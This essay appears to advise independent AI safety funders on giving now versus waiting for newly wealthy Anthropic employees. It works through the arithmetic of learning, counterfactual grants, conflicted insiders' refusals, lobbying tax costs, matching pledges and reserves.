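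More money is still valuable if Coefficient is right that its impact per dollar held steady while its grants more than tripled. But that is no reason for an independent funder to wait for better-informed donors. If a funder holds money back until 2028 for an engineer who then asks Coefficient what to fund, the funder will have waited two years for advice that Coefficient already offers.

Lightcone Commons makes inside knowledge more likely to influence donations. An engineer could invite a colleague to evaluate technical projects, under a pseudonym if necessary. Other donors could then follow the colleague's ranking without seeing any confidential evidence. Habryka expects pseudonymous evaluators to attract less money from new donors, who can't look up their track records.

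Donors can also delegate most of their giving and direct only the part they understand best. If insiders gave AI safety 1% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged, and chose where only a tenth of that money went, they would still direct about $110 million themselves, nearly twice what Longview moved in 2025.

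## What should independent funders do now?

An independent funder in December 2026 can give now or wait to see what insiders fund. Most Anthropic employees can't give away the bulk of their shares until the spring, so it will probably take at least a year to see a reasonable number of their grants.

### Waiting to learn

The usual argument for waiting is that donors learn over time, which has little to do with insiders. In September 2025, Daniel Eth and Ethan Perez published *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now rather than later* on the forum LessWrong. They advised shareholders in leading AI companies who planned to give to AI safety to sell and donate most of that equity immediately, mainly because they expected much more money to reach the field soon and make each dollar less valuable. Some commenters objected that donors would be wiser in a year.

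One commenter illustrated the point with invented numbers. Suppose a donor's favourite project is X, and $1 for X today does as much good as $1.70 for X in a year. A donor certain to choose X should wait only if their investments would grow by more than 70%. But the donor may find something much better than X during that year. The commenter therefore valued $1.40 that could go to any project as highly as $1.70 that had to go to X, so waiting would be justified if the investments would grow by more than 40%.

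These numbers imply that a year of learning makes each dollar do about 21% more good. That would be roughly right if the donor had a one-in-five chance of finding a project twice as good as X. The table shows how the required return changes with the value of learning.

| Extra good per dollar from a year's learning | Return needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 21% (the commenter's example) | 40% |
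| 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 0% |

Ordinary investments don't return 40% a year, though some AI investments have. An adviser to AI safety donors reported in 2026 that a portfolio focused on AI had returned about 65% a year before tax for five years. That is above 40% but below 70%, so the decision in this example would depend on the value of learning. But people whose investments did badly are less likely to mention them, and it would be reckless to plan on five more years of such returns.

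Insiders' knowledge adds little to this case for waiting. In Li's study of medical research, the reviewers knew the applicants' field well and improved the quality of the funded work by 2% to 3%. If insiders' advice increased the good done by each dollar by another 3%, the required return would fall only from 40% to 36%. Insiders could be much more useful in AI safety than those reviewers were in medicine, but they would have to be many times more useful to make waiting worthwhile for an ordinary investor.

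Another commenter replied that donors will be wiser next year mainly because of what people do this year. For example, a funder who pays two teams to build monitoring tools will find out which tool works, but nobody will learn this if every funder waits.

This is a good argument against the whole field waiting, but a weaker one against a single small donor waiting, because that donor can read about the results of other people's grants. However, funders can learn some things only by making grants themselves, such as how often the projects they favour turn out to be disappointing.

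One donor's experience could support either side of the argument. The donor put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund and regretted it a year later, having come to think that the best opportunities weren't charities. They took this as a reason to expect to learn more in the next year. Someone else pointed out that the donor had postponed the decision instead of making a grant, and might have noticed the political opportunities sooner if they had been trying to spend the money well.

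Funders who feel too uncertain to give can list the facts that would change their minds and pay someone to investigate. A funder who doubts that legislators listen to a policy group could spend $30,000 on interviews with legislators' staff before deciding on a $1 million grant.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued for a different kind of wait, until AI is doing much of the work of AI research and progress becomes far faster. In Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson, both researchers there, discuss whether large donors should keep most of their money until then. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by that point, because markets don't yet expect such a change. Donors could also pay for AI systems instead of staff, so a shortage of people would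 no longer slow groups' growth.

In August, Carol N (2026) replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that donors should give much sooner. According to Carol N, MacAskill estimated in an unpublished draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be more like 30–50%. On a budget of $1 billion, that would mean giving $300–500 million instead of $50 million. A US private foundation couldn't simply follow the 5% plan, because the law requires it to spend about 5% of its assets every year.

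Carol N's main objection to waiting is that the other future donors already own AI shares. In the example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding, or wait for the money to grow tenfold. But other donors' AI shares would grow too, so if they would otherwise have given $100 billion a year, they would instead give $1 trillion. The $10 billion from the donor who waited would then be 1% of the total.

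The example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding. This makes waiting look worse than it is, since $1 trillion a year could surely do far more good than $2 billion. But even if the exact numbers are wrong, high returns are less of an advantage when most other donors own the same stock. When the reply first appeared in Manifund's newsletter, one reader doubted that donors could count on the returns, writing that anyone who could pick such investments safely should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

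MacAskill worries that his argument might fail if giving well on a large scale depends on practical lessons that people can learn only one after another. Carol N thinks it does, because new groups take years to find out what works and to earn trust, and funders need practice too. Zuckerberg's gift in Newark gives this worry some support, since pupils' results fell for three years before any improvement appeared. More money or better analysis couldn't have shown in the first year how the pupils would be doing four years later.

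The two sides also differ in what they hope to achieve. In a comment quoted below Carol N's post, Zvi Mowshowitz calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time an intelligence explosion is under way, either humanity will have lost or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. Carol N suggests that MacAskill disagrees because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so he cares more about steering towards the best of them than about preventing extinction. Money may still be able to help with that during an intelligence explosion. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has much less reason to save money for later.

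Some precautions also take a long time to prepare. Another commenter wants researchers to test how crops grow in simulated nuclear winter conditions, and to build pilot factories, well before AI raises the risk of war or pandemics.

The disagreement matters less for most independent funders, because MacAskill and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also accepts that good opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year exist now, so a funder with $5 million can easily find enough of them. His argument for waiting also relies on cheap AI labour and high returns, neither of which depends on insider donors knowing more than current funders.

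### Giving before the money arrives

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) uses simple arithmetic to argue for giving early. He imagines a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. Someone with $200,000 could give it all now or half in each year. Giving the second $100,000 now raises this year's total by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while giving it next year raises that year's total by 1%, from $10 million to $10.1 million.

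How much this matters depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. If every doubling of the charity's budget does the same amount of good, the $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next year. If the good rises with the square root of the budget, the $100,000 does about three times as much.

Kaufman's argument holds even if next year's donors are wiser. Wiser donors will spend their $10 million on the charity's best plans, so the last $100,000 will go to less valuable work. A funder who waits for their advice gains only if the advice makes each dollar do three to nine times as much good. Knowing more about AI models seems unlikely to improve most grants that much, although it could if the money would otherwise be entirely wasted.

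One charity's funding could realistically grow tenfold, but the whole field's will probably grow more slowly. Funders expected to spend about $1.85 billion in 2026. If that continued and insiders each year added 1% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged, total spending would be 1.6 times as large. If every doubling of spending does the same amount of good, a dollar given before the increase would be worth about $1.60 given afterwards, close to the $1.70 in the commenter's invented example. If insiders added 5% a year, the earlier dollar would be worth about $4.

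Kaufman said he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, the listing took a long time, or the employees preferred other causes. The listing has now happened, but it is still unclear what the employees will fund.

Early money should do the most good when it helps a group prepare to use more later. In *how not to fundraise from anthropic staff*, an adviser to donors enriched by AI companies recommends supporting projects now that could use two or three times as much money next year, and says that a serious plan with costs attached stands out. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, is already preparing for more money. According to Pollard, it secured investment this year to supply many more phones so that it can reach more people if donations rise. An AI safety group might train a second research leader or hire someone to run its finances before it asks for $10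 million.

This kind of preparation can go wrong. In 2022 many people left their jobs to start AI safety projects when the FTX Future Fund was giving freely. A few months later FTX collapsed and the money disappeared, leaving more people competing for roughly the amount of funding that had existed before the fund. Funders should therefore prefer preparations that would be useful even if no insider money came, such as training research leaders, over commitments like a ten-year lease on a large office.

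### Choosing between two projects

Kaufman's argument applies only to work that insiders will fund. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* expected a lot of new money for interpretability but little for PauseAI. A funder therefore needs to consider both how good each project is and whether insiders would fund it anyway.

Suppose project A, a tool for inspecting AI models, does 10 units of good per dollar and has an 80% chance of getting the money from insiders if the funder declines. Project B, a policy group that wants binding limits on AI, does 6 units per dollar and has a 20% chance. The funder's gift makes a difference only if insiders wouldn't have paid, so giving to A adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 units per dollar, while giving to B adds 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. The funder should choose B, even though A does more good per dollar.

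This calculation leaves out the value lost to delay. Insiders might not fund A until late 2027, and by then AI models may have changed so much that the tool is less useful. Suppose a year's delay would halve the value of either project. Funding A now would then save half its value even in the 80% of cases where insiders would have paid for it later, which adds 4 units and brings A's total to 6. The same correction raises B from 4.8 to 5.4, so A becomes the better choice. A is better whenever a year's delay would destroy more than about 41% of either project's value.

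The simple calculation also leaves out what insiders do with the money they save. If the funder pays for A, insiders who would have paid for it can fund something else. If their next choice does 5 units of good per dollar, A's total is 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, and B's is 4.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8.

| Good per dollar from the funder's gift | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation | 2 | 4.8 |
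| A year's delay would halve the project's value | 6 | 5.4 |
| No cost of delay, but insiders' next choice is worth 5 per dollar | 6 | 5.8 |

The last row depends on how well informed the new donors are. If they are good at choosing grants, freeing their money for other projects is nearly as useful as funding those projects directly. If they would leave the freed money in a donor-advised fund for years or spend it on something useless, independent funders should avoid paying for what the new donors would fund anyway. An independent funder who trusts the new donors' judgement therefore has less reason to avoid grants they would make, but that trust is not a reason to wait for them to decide.

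Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but a few facts help a funder estimate them. METR refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies, so the chance that they will fund it directly is close to zero. Anthropic doesn't match its employees' gifts to lobbying groups, which makes such gifts less likely. A funder can also ask a group which insiders it has approached and what they said.

### When an insider says no

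Suppose the funder thinks project B is equally likely to be good or bad, then asks an expert with no stake in the matter, who says they would not fund it. If the expert turns down 20 of every 100 good projects and 90 of every 100 bad ones, the chance that B is good falls from 50% to 20 in 110, or about 18%.

Now suppose the person is an insider who turns down 90% of projects like B, good or bad, out of loyalty to their employer. They would refuse 90 of the good ones and 90 of the bad ones, so the chance that B is good is still 50%. A funder who treated this refusal like the unconflicted expert's would wrongly drop a project that was as promising as before.

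Real insiders will usually fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose an engineer knows a lot but dislikes campaigns against AI companies, and turns down 90% of good projects like B and 99% of bad ones. If B starts with a 50% chance of being good, the engineer's refusal lowers that chance only to about 48%, but their support raises it to about 91%, because they are ten times as likely to fund a good project as a bad one. An Anthropic employee who pays for a campaign that Anthropic opposes therefore gives much stronger evidence about its quality than one who declines.

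If the same engineer rejects an interpretability project, that opinion deserves more weight, because the company's interests give the engineer little reason to reject it. A funder can also ask why. An answer like "Someone tried this last year and it didn't work" is informative even if the engineer can't share details for confidentiality reasons. "These people don't understand how hard the problem is" may just reflect loyalty to the company.

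Several refusals are stronger evidence than one only if the people reached them separately. If two unconflicted experts with the same record independently turned B down, the chance that it was good would fall to about 5%, but it would stay at 18% if the second had simply adopted the first one's opinion. An unanswered email isn't a refusal, since new donors are busy and get a lot of email.

### Paying for scrutiny and lobbying

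On the simple calculation, independent funders should favour projects that insiders are unlikely to fund, including independent scrutiny of AI companies. Money from unconnected donors also protects a watchdog against capture. If an evaluator limits gifts from any one company's staff to 20% of its budget, each extra dollar from other donors lets it accept another 25 cents from that company's staff without exceeding the limit.

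A company decides what an evaluator sees of its internal models, so doubling the evaluator's budget might produce twice as many tests of public models and nothing new about the internal ones, which matter most. Independent funders can partly avoid this problem by paying for work that needs little access, such as checking companies' published claims or investigating incidents in which AI models attacked outside computer systems.

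*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a 2026 forum post, argues that individual donors should fund lobbying through 501(c)(4) groups because most institutional funders can fund little of it. The post reports that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it calls the biggest AI safety group of this type, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying that year. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because those companies also lobby about taxes, trade and other issues, and the post also mentions a $20 million gift from Anthropic to Public First Action.

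The post also explains what giving up the tax deduction costs. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. US law now excludes the first 0.5% of income, or $25,000, from the deduction. Deducting the remaining $975,000 at a 35% tax rate saves $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could instead give $658,750 to a lobbying group, which isn't deductible, but the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. The figures are different for gifts of shares because of capital gains tax.

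With the same tax treatment, an early Anthropic employee whose charitable gifts the company matches three to one would do more good by funding a lobbying group only if it did about six times as much good per dollar as a charity. Without that match, independent donors give up much less by funding lobbying, regardless of how much either kind of donor knows about AI.

The quality of lobbying groups is harder to judge, because lobbyists do much of their work in private and a law can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to any one of them. A commenter on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* agreed with the general case for giving to 501(c)(4) groups but found it hard to tell which were effective or short of money. Commenters on the post from 2026 pointed out that several charities that campaign for AI limits are short of money too, so a donor can fund neglected work without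 giving up the tax deduction.

Its evidence that current funders spend little in this area also has a weakness. The author searched for the word "policy" in the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 and found only three policy grants. A commenter quickly named several others worth more than $1 million each, though all seem to have gone to charities.

US law limits how much each person can give to a candidate's campaign, so a founder with $20 billion can give no more than an ordinary donor, and new wealth can't crowd out these gifts in the usual way. One adviser quoted in the post estimated that donations to politicians and political committees were about five times as effective as donations to the best 501(c)(4) groups, but the author hadn't checked this. Only US citizens and permanent residents can make such donations, which are public, and a donor's reputation can hurt the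 candidate.

### Helping new donors choose

An independent funder can also influence how insiders give by publishing the reasons for its grants. A commenter on Eth and Perez's post thought that a donor who made a substantial gift and explained it well could noticeably multiply its effect, because others would follow. A new donor with a full-time job could learn a lot from a two-page account of why someone funded one group and turned down another.

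Published reasoning could also make donors' errors more alike. If fifty engineers copy one independent funder, the field has more money but no more independent judgements. Publishing evidence that readers can judge for themselves is more useful, such as what a group promised, what it delivered and what criticisms other experts made. A funder could also publish predictions, such as that a group will release a working tool by June 2028, so that others can later check the funder's judgement. However, it will often have to leave out its most valuable information, such as criticism of a weak manager, which people share more freely in private.

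A matching pledge may attract insiders to a project they would otherwise overlook. Suppose an independent funder offers a project $1 million if insiders give the same amount by the end of 2027, and the offer raises the chance of such a gift from 20% to 40%. The project would then receive $800,000 on average (40% of $2 million). If the funder gave the $1 million unconditionally, the project would receive $1.2 million on average, including the 20% chance of a gift from insiders.

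The pledge leaves the funder with $600,000 on average to spend elsewhere. That money makes up for B's loss of $400,000 only if it does at least two thirds as much good per dollar as B would have done. The calculation also leaves out the harm to B of waiting a year for an answer. Matching therefore makes most sense for projects that can wait and that insiders might well support if someone pointed them out.

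A matching pledge changes what insiders' gifts achieve only if the funder would withhold the money when insiders don't give. If the funder would give the money anyway, the pledge is misleading, and technically minded donors will probably notice. Projects that insiders are likely to reject out of loyalty need unconditional gifts, because a matching pledge would give those insiders control over the independent money too.

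Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a closer partnership. An employee with shares they couldn't sell would choose a charity, and an outside donor would give it cash in exchange for the employee's financial interest in some of the shares. Anthropic wasn't very interested as of April 2025. The swap would also turn an independent funder into one with a stake in Anthropic.

A looser version would let the insider choose some of the outside donor's grants now, in return for the outside donor choosing some of the insider's grants later. A court would probably not enforce such a promise, and donors who only partly agree could easily end up in a dispute over it. Most employees' shares become available by May 2027, so neither arrangement would make grants happen much sooner.

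### Keeping a reserve

Independent funders should keep a reserve outside donor-advised funds for opportunities that appear suddenly. One donor had put a whole year's giving into such a fund before coming across AIGS Canada, which informs members of Canada's parliament about the risks of advanced AI. The group urgently needed money, was not a registered charity and didn't want to depend on foreign donors. The donor found other money for it, but regretted not having more available.

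A reserve would also help if insiders' money didn't arrive. Suppose several good groups have hired staff expecting large gifts, and Anthropic's share price then falls by 70%. An independent funder with a reserve could keep the best of them open for a year. But the reserve shouldn't be held in AI shares, which would have fallen at the same time. This conflicts with the strategy of Jaan Tallinn and Epoch AI, who hold AI investments to have more to spend if AI advances quickly. A funder can't prepare fully for both outcomes with the same money.

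Any reserve can easily become permanent, because there will always be another model release or election to wait for. The people in charge may also care about different things by the time they spend the money. Forethought's podcast raises this second risk and discusses irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation so that one's future self can't redirect it. A small funder could more simply write down what the reserve is for and the date on which it will give away whatever is left.

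Coefficient Giving, the largest current funder, seems to be moving towards faster spending. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends", Pollard reports. He was talking about expected new money for many causes, so this is only indirect evidence about AI safety. But Coefficient has better access than most to people at Anthropic, and it doesn't appear to be waiting for them to take over the funding.

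### Asking insiders for advice

Independent funders can ask a few engineers from different AI companies to review their shortlist as advisers without a vote. This would give funders some of the insiders' knowledge before those insiders start donating, and people with no stake in an AI company would still make the decision.

The arrangement works best for narrow questions, such as whether a test is likely to be too easy for next year's models or whether a proposed tool relies on something that models no longer do. Advisers have little personal reason to mislead anyone about these. Asking the same engineers whether a campaign for strict limits deserves money would raise all the problems of loyalty and self-interest.

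An adviser without a vote can still strongly influence a funder, especially one who doesn't understand the technology. Paying advisers a flat fee wouldn't remove their bias, as Moore and colleagues' experiments showed. A funder can reduce the problem by removing applicants' names where possible, so that advisers can't as easily favour former colleagues, and by collecting written answers before the advisers talk to one another.

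Confidentiality is harder to get around, because the funder may get only an unexplained "no". To learn how far to trust each adviser, a funder can ask for the chance that a project will meet its goals, record the answers and check them two years later. This test is slow, and a funder who makes ten grants a year will get only twenty results from two years of grants. That is enough to identify a very poor adviser but not to distinguish a good one from a lucky one.
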